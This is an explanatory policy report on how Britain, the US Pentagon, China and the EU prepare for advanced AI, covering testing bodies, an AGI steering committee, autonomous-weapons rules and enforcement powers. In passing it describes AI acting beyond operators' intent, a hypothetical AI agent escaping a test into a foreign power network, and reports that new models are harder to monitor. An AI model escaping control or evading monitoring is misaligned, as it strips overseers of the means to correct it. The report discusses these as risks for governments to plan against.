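Its advice can reach the top of government quickly. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Burnham a four-page letter. The institute warned that companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, although it was "highly uncertain" about this. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also said current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would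 work on more powerful systems. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day and published it that afternoon. In the United States, by contrast, officials had told CAISI in June to stop publishing its findings.

According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham then announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and proposed four principles for an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He also asked AI companies to be open about risks and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. None of this gave the institute or a minister the power to delay a release.

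Suppose the institute discovers, ten days before a launch, that a new model can break into software that many hospitals use. The company can fix the model or postpone the launch. If it does neither, ministers can try to persuade it or criticise it in public, while the NCSC warns hospitals to update their software. If the updates take a month, most of the hospitals will still be exposed on launch day. The Commons committee argues more generally that finding weaknesses protects essential services only if someone can identify the affected systems and install the fixes.

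The institute's influence on emergency planning is harder to trace. On the day he published the letter, Burnham also described a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, but the immediate reason for the review was an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. He said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the hackers had used AI, though investigators had not finished their work. The partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory lets military scientists learn what the institute finds, but it does not oblige anyone to change a military plan.

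### Can other governments copy it?

The institute is good evidence that a government can build technical skill quickly. Within three years Britain had a team that leading developers trusted with unreleased models, and software that evaluators in other countries adopted. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. The institute also survived a change of government. Sunak, a Conservative, founded it, and Burnham, who leads a Labour government, has credited him for it.

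The institute had advantages that an ordinary department lacks, including steady funding, backing from the prime minister's office and a mission that attracts researchers who could earn more elsewhere. A hundred such people may be enough to test a few companies' models. But thousands of public bodies need someone who can judge an AI product or repair a network after an attack, and few specialists would take a pay cut to do that work.

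Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should rely less on early access to new models. They suggest that it help private British firms become trusted AI testers, with a national body certifying those that meet its standards, and that it do more research on verifying what AI systems and agents are doing. This would make the institute useful even when it could not get the newest models. The work would also take up the time of the institute's technical staff, whom Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching. After a year or two without new models, the institute would know less about the systems its standards were meant to cover.

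There is a reasonable case for leaving the institute without the power to stop a release. Companies may share more with researchers who cannot punish them, and the institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to impose requirements on developers. But this argument applies only to the institute. Parliament could give the power to a minister or a regulator, who would use the institute's evidence and answer for the decision. The Commons committee wants government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable, and lists the lack of any power to halt a deployment among the ten gaps it identifies.

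Ministers have become more open to new rules. In his April answer, Narayan wanted nearly all AI regulated where people use it, which leaves most of the work to existing regulators. In a September letter to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, Narayan (2026) said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Burnham's November principles included independent experts who might work inside AI companies. Byrne replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. If checks remain voluntary, companies can keep deciding how much of the results others see.

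Even a testing body with every power it wanted could not make a country ready by itself. The Treasury's October package shows how much else the government thinks it needs to pay for:

| Purpose | New money |
|---|---|
| Biological threats: an AI laboratory, surveillance and medical countermeasures | £165 million |
| The AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| A centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70 million |
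| A "National Cyber Shield" that uses AI agents for defence | £60 million |

The institute gets less than a third of the total. The biological laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in credits to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so Britain's defences will depend on companies whose models the institute tests.

The other defences also need more than money. A bill before Parliament would require essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, and would impose larger fines on those that neglect security. The government has promised only to review whether its own services should follow the same rules, even though the November attack hit one of its largest departments.

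## The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Section 1535 of the US defence act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee of senior officials must plan for AI more advanced than any that exists today, including AGI, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. No public record shows that it has met. Section 1533 of the same act creates a separate team to assess the AI models the Pentagon already uses.

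### From Senator Rounds's bill to section 1535

The committee began as a proposal in a bill by Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota. He introduced the bill on 31 July 2025 with one Democratic co-sponsor, according to AIP's *A bill to require the Secretary of Defense to establish the Artificial* (2025). The bill, U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), called the body the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" and gave it only duties related to AGI.

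Congress kept the committee's members and dates but changed its name and broadened its scope. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) requires the committee to write a policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, with AGI as only one example. The broader scope makes it harder for officials to delay the work by arguing about whether AGI is possible.

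Congress also dropped the bill's definition of AGI without replacing it. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* uses IBM's definition, under which AGI matches or exceeds people "across any task". The committee could report that AGI is decades away if it adopts a standard that high, or that it may be two years away if it adopts something like Shane Legg's "minimal AGI". Congress should therefore check which definition the committee used before interpreting its forecast.

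Rounds had wanted the committee to consider unusual ways of paying for AGI, such as loan guarantees and purchase commitments, in which the government promises to buy a product once it exists. The final act mentions only "broad resource requirements", but it adds meetings at least every three months and more work on how advanced AI would affect military commanders.

### Members and duties

The committee has two leaders: the Pentagon's deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The act names 11 other members: the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries, including the one in charge of the budget, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. They must:

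- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems that do not exist yet;
- forecast which models, chips and infrastructure could lead to AGI, over several time horizons;
- assess how rivals might pursue and use advanced AI, and develop defences against it;
- analyse what advanced AI in military networks would mean for training, doctrine and future commanders;
- produce a strategy with ethical and technical limits, resource needs and measurable goals.

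The strategy has to cover people's ability to override AI, which requires more than an off switch. Suppose an AI system directs a base's air defences and picks targets faster than officers can check them. If an officer suspects a fault during an attack and switches the system off, the base may have no working defence. The Pentagon would have to decide in advance what takes over, and keep enough trained people to run it.

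The report must be unclassified, but it may have a classified annex. The deputy secretary has to publish the unclassified part, which will give the public its first good chance to judge the committee's work.

### What is known about the committee's progress

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public material as of 30 June 2026 showing that the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or held a first meeting, and none has appeared since. The Pentagon does not have to announce either step, so the lack of public material is only weak evidence that nothing has happened. Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March to ask for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days.

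Even if the committee started on time, it may have only three or four meetings before its report is due. The act gives it no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will send subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress but leaves the difficult disagreements for later. They also note that the committee continues until 31 December 2027 but isn't required to give Congress anything after the report. Those 11 months could be its most useful, because the services could start carrying out its recommendations, but Congress would probably have to keep asking about them.

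### The framework for assessing current models

Under the section 1533 team's common framework, the depth of an assessment will depend on how risky the particular use is, so a model should need less scrutiny when it drafts travel memos than when it helps choose targets.

In principle, sections 1533 and 1535 fit together well. The committee could tell the team which future abilities to test for, and the team could tell the committee how quickly those abilities are appearing. But section 1535 does not mention the team, and the dates make cooperation difficult:

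| Deadline | Committee (section 1535) | Assessment team (section 1533) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Set up | |
| 1 June 2026 | | Set up |
| 1 January 2027 | | Leads named for specialised areas |
| 31 January 2027 | Report to Congress | |
| 1 June 2027 | | Framework finished |
| 31 December 2027 | Committee ends | |
| 1 January 2028 | | Major systems assessed |
| 31 December 2030 | | Team ends |

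The committee has to report four months before the framework is due, and it closes the day before the deadline for the first assessments. Unless the team finishes early, the committee will not see a full set of results. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who belongs to both, could pass on early findings.

Section 1533 also leaves out some of the systems the committee most needs to know about. It requires assessments only of "major" systems, defined as those with at least 500 users in the department each year, and excludes systems still in research or testing. The GenAI.mil chatbots easily qualify, but a powerful hacking model used by 40 specialists would not, even though the committee could learn much more from it about where AI is heading. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress ask how the Pentagon plans to assess such systems.

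The Pentagon must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of the team's main milestones, so Congress will hear more from the team than from the AGI committee.

### Five problems for defence planners

Neither provision says which dangers matter most. A RAND paper by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), offers a useful list. Mitre also testified in March 2025 to a Senate subcommittee that Rounds chaired, as recorded in Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), four months before Rounds introduced the bill. Each of the five problems calls for different decisions from the Pentagon:

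| Problem | How it could arise | A decision for planners |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive new weapons | One country suddenly gains an ability that others cannot counter, such as a cyberattack that disables their defences | How much to spend on getting there first, and how much on surviving if a rival does |
| Shifts in power | AGI gradually changes which economies and armed forces are strongest | Which forces to expand and which to shrink |
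| Wider access to weapons of mass destruction | AI helps people without specialist training to make a pathogen, for example | How to protect troops from attackers whom no intelligence service is watching |
| AI that acts on its own | A system pursues aims that its operators did not intend | Which powers to withhold from AI |
| Instability | Fear of a rival's progress makes a government rush or attack early | What to reveal to rivals and what to keep secret |

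The committee's duties cover some of these problems better than others. The act repeatedly mentions rivals' AI, and its requirement on human override addresses AI that acts on its own. Its wording on "adversaries" fits a hostile state or terrorist group better than a lone person using a chatbot. None of the duties requires the committee to consider how the Chinese government might view the Pentagon's own preparations, although instability depends heavily on that.

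Solving one problem can make another worse. If intelligence agencies learned that a rival was 18 months from a decisive cyber weapon, the Pentagon could try to finish its own first. It might then have to deploy a poorly tested system, which would increase the risk that the AI does something nobody intended. If the rival found out, it might use its own weapon early. A committee that assigned each problem to a separate office could easily miss these conflicts.

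### Plans and budgets made years ahead

Armed forces must make many decisions long before they know what AI will be able to do. A warship ordered in 2027 may still be in service in the 2060s. The Pentagon also plans its spending five years at a time. It revises the plan every year, but money already promised to large programmes is hard to move.

Suppose the Army has to decide how many intelligence analysts it will need in 2032. If AGI is available by then, it might need 500 people to direct and check the machines. If not, it might need 2,000. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average is 1,250, but hiring that many would leave the Army with 750 too many analysts with AGI and 750 too few without it. It would do better to hire in annual steps and train analysts for other jobs as well. That costs more than a fixed plan that happens to be right, but much less than one that is badly wrong.

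This kind of flexibility is easier with people and software than with ships and bases. For equipment that will last decades, planners can leave spare electrical power and space for new computers, and avoid designs that work only if AI stays roughly as it is.

Funding could lag well behind the committee's advice. The president normally sends Congress a budget request in February, so the request for fiscal 2028 should be almost complete when the committee reports. The first budget the report could shape from the start is the one for fiscal 2029, which begins on 1 October 2028. By then the report would be 20 months old and the committee would have been closed for nine months. Congress could act sooner by adding money to the 2028 budget.

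In June 2026, Representative Pat Harrigan proposed an amendment to the next defence act that would connect forecasts to military plans more directly (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to define several tiers of AGI, run wargames and write response plans that include AI developers and data-centre operators. Within a year, the Pentagon would have to produce a plan for using the findings in its contingency and campaign plans and in deciding where to send forces.

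The amendment would also have the Pentagon assess whether it should build AGI in a secure central project. Such a project would be enormous, but the rest of the proposal is more modest, and wargames could start without waiting for a new budget cycle. Unlike section 1535, the amendment sets staffing requirements. At least half of the technical staff would need graduate-level education or equivalent experience in AI or a related field, and the Pentagon would have to report each year how many posts it had filled.

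### Three of ten posts filled

That last requirement would address an existing weakness. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of military AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, according to a GAO audit published on 14 October and reported in Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The office belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who leads the section 1533 team and sits on the AGI committee. Officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

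According to the same audit, the Pentagon's existing council for coordinating its work on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials had other priorities. During that time, four parts of the department ran into problems that they thought the council could have helped with. The council still has no charter setting out how often it must meet. Section 1535 does set a minimum for the AGI committee, but officials with other priorities could still come to its meetings unprepared.

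Officials reported 378 uses of AI across the department in February. Three people could not oversee all of these closely, although the services and agencies do much of the checking themselves. GAO surveyed ten of these organisations about one use of AI each, and nine had set up oversight bodies or taken steps to do so. But the Marine Corps had no responsible-AI tools for classified networks, and the Air Force lacked information about the data and algorithms in suppliers' models. The survey is too small to show how common such gaps are. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

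The Pentagon accepted the audit's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage, but it may not act on them quickly. GAO had earlier asked the department to finish defining who belongs to its AI workforce. The Pentagon produced a plan for this in August 2024, but the recommendation was still open in May 2026. Until the department knows which AI specialists it has, the committee will struggle to say how many more it needs.

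In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its AI office down a level, and the office now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. Some analysts feared its work would get less attention, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), but Andrew Mapes, a senior official there, said the move helped the office work faster. Both could be right, because research staff may help the office deliver software quickly, while its safety concerns have to pass through another level to reach the deputy secretary. The committee could partly make up for this by giving the office's head a regular meeting with the deputy secretary. In November the Pentagon renamed the AI office the "Super Intelligence Office", but its mission stayed the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

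### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon already has a policy on human control over AI, one of the committee's hardest subjects. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A person does not have to approve every shot. An officer may study an area, decide to launch a weapon there and let it find and attack targets without further instructions.

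Senior officials normally review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before its use in operations. Of the committee's two leaders, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs is one of the officials who must approve the weapon at each stage, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for an urgent military need. Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to report and explain any waiver to Congress within 30 days.

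NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon has not published a revised directive, and no public record shows whether it met the deadline. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change, so some members of Congress may know more.

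An update would have to deal with software that does most of the target selection. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the whole AI-enabled "kill chain", from combining sensor data to deciding what to strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selects each target, and such weapons can usually avoid the senior review. But if software recommends 80 targets an hour and one operator approves them, the operator has 45 seconds for each. That may be enough time to notice a school on the map, but not to question why the software chose the building. A definition based on who gives final approval would not distinguish these approvals from decisions that a person has thought through.

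The delay matters because the Pentagon is expanding its autonomous forces in the meantime. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials had been ordered to settle its details soon. Drafts of the next defence act would also require new rules. The House version would allow a year for them after the act becomes law, and would require procedures to identify the commanders responsible for starting, supervising and stopping an attack. The Senate version is more detailed but does not specify what would happen to waivers.

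### Does planning for AGI distract from present needs?

Improve the News' *NDAA Bill Proposes Pentagon AI Futures Committee for AGI Preparedness* raises the main objection, that the committee might "divert focus from practical AI capabilities that matter now". This has some force given the staff shortage. The Pentagon still has unfinished tasks from 2022 and has published no update to its weapons policy, and its testing guidance sets no threshold for when a model has drifted far enough to need retraining. Fixing these problems would help troops this year, while nobody can say when AGI will arrive or what it will look like.

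China's progress doesn't by itself justify a committee, although the usual argument for one is that rivals will not wait and that a military which starts preparing only once AGI exists will be too late. That progress is a good reason to forecast and to protect American systems, but the Pentagon could do both without a committee.

Much of the work is useful no matter when AGI arrives. Commanders already need ways to override AI, and the Pentagon already needs people who can test it. Some officials also take the more extreme risks seriously. In a September 2026 survey, dozens of current and former officials put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10% or more (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*). Nearly half of all respondents had served in the Defense Department. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer, so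 the survey is better evidence that the concern exists inside government than of how common it is.

The committee would also take little of its members' time. If its 13 named members met for two hours every three months, they would spend 104 hours a year between them. Writing the forecasts and the report would take more staff time. If the staff came from the three people overseeing responsible AI, the objection would be right, because the Pentagon would be taking people away from current systems to write about future ones. Adding a few analysts would avoid this.

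The greater risk is probably that the committee does too little. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Under Section 1535, the committee is to examine that trade-off for much more powerful systems, and its members would need time and independent advice to reach a different conclusion from their own department's.

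## How China and the European Union are preparing

China's main AI plan aims to spread existing AI through the economy and the government, and does not mention AGI. The European Union relies more on law. Since 2 August 2026 its officials have been able to demand access to the most advanced models and to fine developers that refuse. EU member states remain responsible for defence and for vetting people who handle secrets. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

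### China's "AI Plus" plan

China's cabinet, the State Council, released the plan on 26 August 2025. China's State Council, in *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), set targets for three dates:

- By 2027, "new generation" smart devices and AI agents should reach a penetration rate above 70%.
- By 2030, that rate should exceed 90%.
- By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

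The first two targets are hard to check because the plan does not define "penetration rate". The devices it covers include AI-powered phones, connected cars and smart wearables. If the rate means the share of people who own such a device, China could get most of the way to the target as people replace their old phones. If it means the share of companies whose daily work depends on AI agents, 70% by 2027 would be extremely ambitious. An official announcement that China had met the target would mean little unless the government also published how it calculated the rate.

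The plan covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Officials are to use AI for public services, bidding on public contracts, disaster warnings and rescue work. The plan also provides for a system that tolerates failed trials, which might make officials less afraid to experiment. Only one clause mentions national security, and it gives no detail. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates the work, while regions and ministries adapt it to local conditions.

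Later plans follow the same approach. The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan called for fully implementing AI Plus. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated two further plans, one for education and one for manufacturing. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* includes selecting 1,000 companies as models for others.

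Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines than about AGI, partly because Chinese companies have less computing power and capital than their American rivals. Some of these companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about achieving AGI.

China may still be working towards AGI. The AI Plus plan also supports research into new model designs and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, both of which an AGI programme would need, and a government might leave its most ambitious project out of a public document. The plan is good evidence of what Beijing wants local officials and companies to do now, but weak evidence of what China's leading laboratories are trying to build.

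### Emergency planning and model testing in China

AI Plus calls for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, but it sets no threshold for an emergency and does not name the agency that would declare one. The risks it lists, such as hallucinations and biased algorithms, are mostly faults of present AI. China's national emergency response plan, revised in early 2025, lists AI security alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. This puts AI on the agenda of emergency officials, but it does not show that anyone has rehearsed a response.

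Chinese statements on the subject are also easy to misread because the word *anquan* means both "safety" (protection from accidents) and "security" (protection from attackers). An official who promises to improve AI *anquan* could mean either.

China's government has had legal power over public AI services since August 2023, when its interim rules on generative AI took effect. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. Political content is a major concern of these checks, so passing them is weak evidence about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

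China's closest counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and a research academy under the industry ministry. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published tests of models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological misuse. There is little public evidence on whether developers give these institutions unreleased models to test, or whether a bad result has ever delayed a release.

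### How the Chinese army buys AI

Purchasing records show in more detail what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants from AI. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, none of them for a major weapons system. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to forecast social unrest from news and social media, detect ships and submarines, or generate deepfakes.

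Most of the requests involved small budgets and short schedules, and many gave the supplier only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues read this as a sign that the PLA is trying out many ideas and expects some to fail. These deadlines aren't directly comparable to the two years that an ordinary contract can take at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, because the Chinese deadlines start when the two sides sign, while the American figure covers the time before that.

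Many requests also exclude companies less than three years old, which could keep out some of the most inventive ones. The rule has exceptions, since the PLA has asked for models from DeepSeek, founded in 2023.

The army is especially interested in software that advises commanders, because it doubts its own officers' judgement. This could be dangerous in a crisis. If such a system mistook a routine American exercise for preparation for an attack, an officer whose judgement the army already doubts might find it hard to overrule the system.

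A companion study, CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military Civil Fusion*, found 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from the same two years, naming 1,560 winning organisations. Only 338 of them (22%) won more than once. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties still lead. The PLA seems to be trying out many newcomers on small projects while giving much of the repeat business to organisations it knows.

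These records have serious limits. They leave out everything classified, and they show what the army asked for but not whether it worked or whether troops use it. The 9,000 documents include early notices of intent as well as formal tenders, so one purchase may appear more than once. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual documents, so their interpretation is hard to check. The documents all predate AI Plus, so they can't show what the plan has changed.

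### How AGI could shift power between Washington and Beijing

The think tank CNAS took up the larger question of what AGI would do to the rivalry. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI exists or is about to, and describes its own method as "informed speculation". It identifies five ways either country could gain or lose power:

1. faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
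2. influence over the information people around the world see;
3. new military capabilities;
4. large-scale misalignment or loss of control over the AI;
5. political effects that follow from the others.

The study's main argument is that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant. It would still have to apply the technology to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes this might not work. If the United States built AGI a year before China, but American agencies needed 30 months to put it to use and Chinese agencies needed 12, the Chinese agencies would be using AGI six months earlier. On this view, AI Plus could be useful preparation for AGI, even though it never mentions AGI, because it gives offices and factories practice in changing how they work.

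The argument is weaker when applied to military power and loss of control. A small team could use AGI to find flaws in a rival's networks without waiting for the rest of the government to adopt it. A system that escaped its developers' control could do harm before any agency had bought it.

CNAS concludes that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Its study divides the future into four phases, from the United States and China both pursuing AGI to both having it. CNAS warns that the phases may blur together if nobody can observe when AGI arrives. A plan that takes effect only "when China has AGI" might therefore never be triggered. Tracking computing power and tests of particular abilities, as CNAS recommends, would give officials earlier signals to act on.

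Other recommendations are more aggressive. CNAS wants the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. An exercise could show officials that a plan would fail, before they try it. But if China learned of serious preparations to intervene, it might hide its progress or speed up its work. CNAS accepts that rivalry and coordination will conflict, and it also recommends diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI.

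### The incident channel and human control

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They opened a new dialogue in September 2026, as President Xi Jinping visited Washington, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The two governments then announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Their statements, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House writes "SI" and Beijing writes "AI". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

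The channel could help if, for example, an AI agent escaped from an American test and entered a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack. American officials could quickly tell them what the agent was, how to stop it and what the United States was doing about it.

For that to work, the American government would first have to know about the escape. The Hugging Face breach took months to come to light, so a channel between governments would be of limited use unless companies report breaches faster. The quoted statements also do not define an incident or name the offices that would answer a call. Trust is another problem, because a government that had ordered a real attack would also call it an accident. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. Regular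 test messages about minor incidents would be an easy way to start.

The statements on human control add less. Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’* that China's account of the September talks included that phrase. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement included this agreement. Even in writing, "involved" would be a weak standard, because it covers an officer who approves a machine's recommendation after a few seconds, and neither military would have to change its weapons or training to comply.

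### The EU AI Office's powers

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules. Since August 2025, developers have had to notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, and to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists what the Office has been able to do since 2 August 2026:

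- request information;
- request access to a model and evaluate it;
- require the developer to reduce a risk;
- impose a fine of up to 3% of global annual turnover;
- restrict a model's sale, or have the developer withdraw or recall it.

A company with €50 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if the discussions fail.

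The Commission may also appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. Detailed rules for evaluations took effect on 10 August, according to the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the draft rules allowed officials to request source code, model weights and access to the computers that host the model. Evaluators with the weights could study a model much more closely than they could by sending it questions, but the Office would then have to keep the weights secure.

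The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from civil-society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers who want the Commission to go further. They point out that the strictest duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask for staff and tools to verify claims about computing power and test results.

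Staffing makes that difficult. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 employees when enforcement began, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them joined those two teams, the teams would have 110 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office but can't replace full-time testers.

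### Five months to get Mythos

The EU has sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model in an effort involving ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos could outperform people at finding and exploiting security flaws. Commission officials planned to ask for access, but one person familiar with the talks said this would probably need US government approval (Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*). Anthropic agreed in principle in June, but on 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer had not led to access after a US export ban, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

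ENISA finally had Mythos by 10 September. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ENISA received within about a week of its release on 3 September. The Commission had warned in the spring that it would use the powers it was due to gain in August to get Mythos if necessary, but it has not said whether this pressure led to ENISA's access. It is unclear which version ENISA received, and with what safeguards.

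The case is therefore weak evidence that the new powers work, and better evidence that a foreign government can delay access whatever European law allows. Open-weight models avoid this problem. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European systems.

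### What EU member states keep for themselves

Under the EU treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The AI Office can examine a model that a company sells in Europe, but it has no authority over how the French or Polish army uses the same model. National authorities also vet people who need security clearances, including those who work for EU institutions.

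If the Office found that a new model could break into communications software used by several European armies, its evaluators might not be able to see which units were exposed, because each defence ministry keeps that information secret. The Office could warn the governments, but each would decide for itself how quickly to install a fix. A few large countries could probably manage this well, but smaller ones may have nobody with both the clearance and the skill to judge the warning.

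Representatives of EU member states discuss advanced AI at the AI Board. In November, the board heard a presentation on a "Transformative AI Strategy for Europe" from one of its authors. The title suggests an interest in systems well beyond today's, but the presentation does not commit any government to a budget or a military plan.

### Comparison with a voluntary scheme

Under its scheme for testing models before release, the US cannot compel companies to provide access. The EU now can, and China has broad power over companies on its own territory. Yet Britain's AI Security Institute, which also relies on voluntary access, got Mythos before its release and months before ENISA did. A government with good relations and skilled testers can evidently get a model sooner than one with a legal right that has only just taken effect. The power to compel access is more useful when a company stops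 cooperating, particularly after an embarrassing incident. But the threat of withdrawal from the market is weaker for a model like Mythos, which was never on general sale.

Unlike the European Union and the United States, China has a single national target for AI adoption with a set date, though its own officials will report the results. The EU's AI Act deals more with controlling AI than with buying it. Some of its duties for high-risk uses will not apply until December 2027, which gives European public bodies more time to adopt AI but leaves people without some protections until then. The American testing scheme does not cover adoption, but the growth of GenAI.mil shows that rapid adoption can happen alongside voluntary testing.

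China, the United States and the EU all need public money for their preparations, and none has secured all of it. Under AI Plus, China promises state funding, "patient capital" and government purchases but names no sum, so local governments and companies may have to find much of the money. American developers provide their models for testing, while Congress funds a small testing centre. In Europe, developers pay to assess their own risks, and the EU budget pays for the staff who check those assessments. The Commission can already fine a large developer more than a billion euros, but it must wait for the 2027 budget to hire 38 more people to help decide when a fine is justified.

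## How analysts test whether a plan is realistic

A plan backed by a strong law can still fail for lack of staff, as may happen at the EU's AI Office. Analysts look for such weaknesses by asking who would carry out a plan and with what resources, checking it against many possible crises, and rehearsing it in exercises. In 2026, researchers also assessed the readiness of 24 countries and asked American national security practitioners how likely humans are to lose control of AI.

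### Six questions about any plan

States need to know well before a crisis who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise, as Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. In practice this comes down to six questions:

- Legal power: which law allows the action, and can a company refuse?
- Money: has the legislature already provided it?
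- Staff: do the people exist, and do they have the clearances they need?
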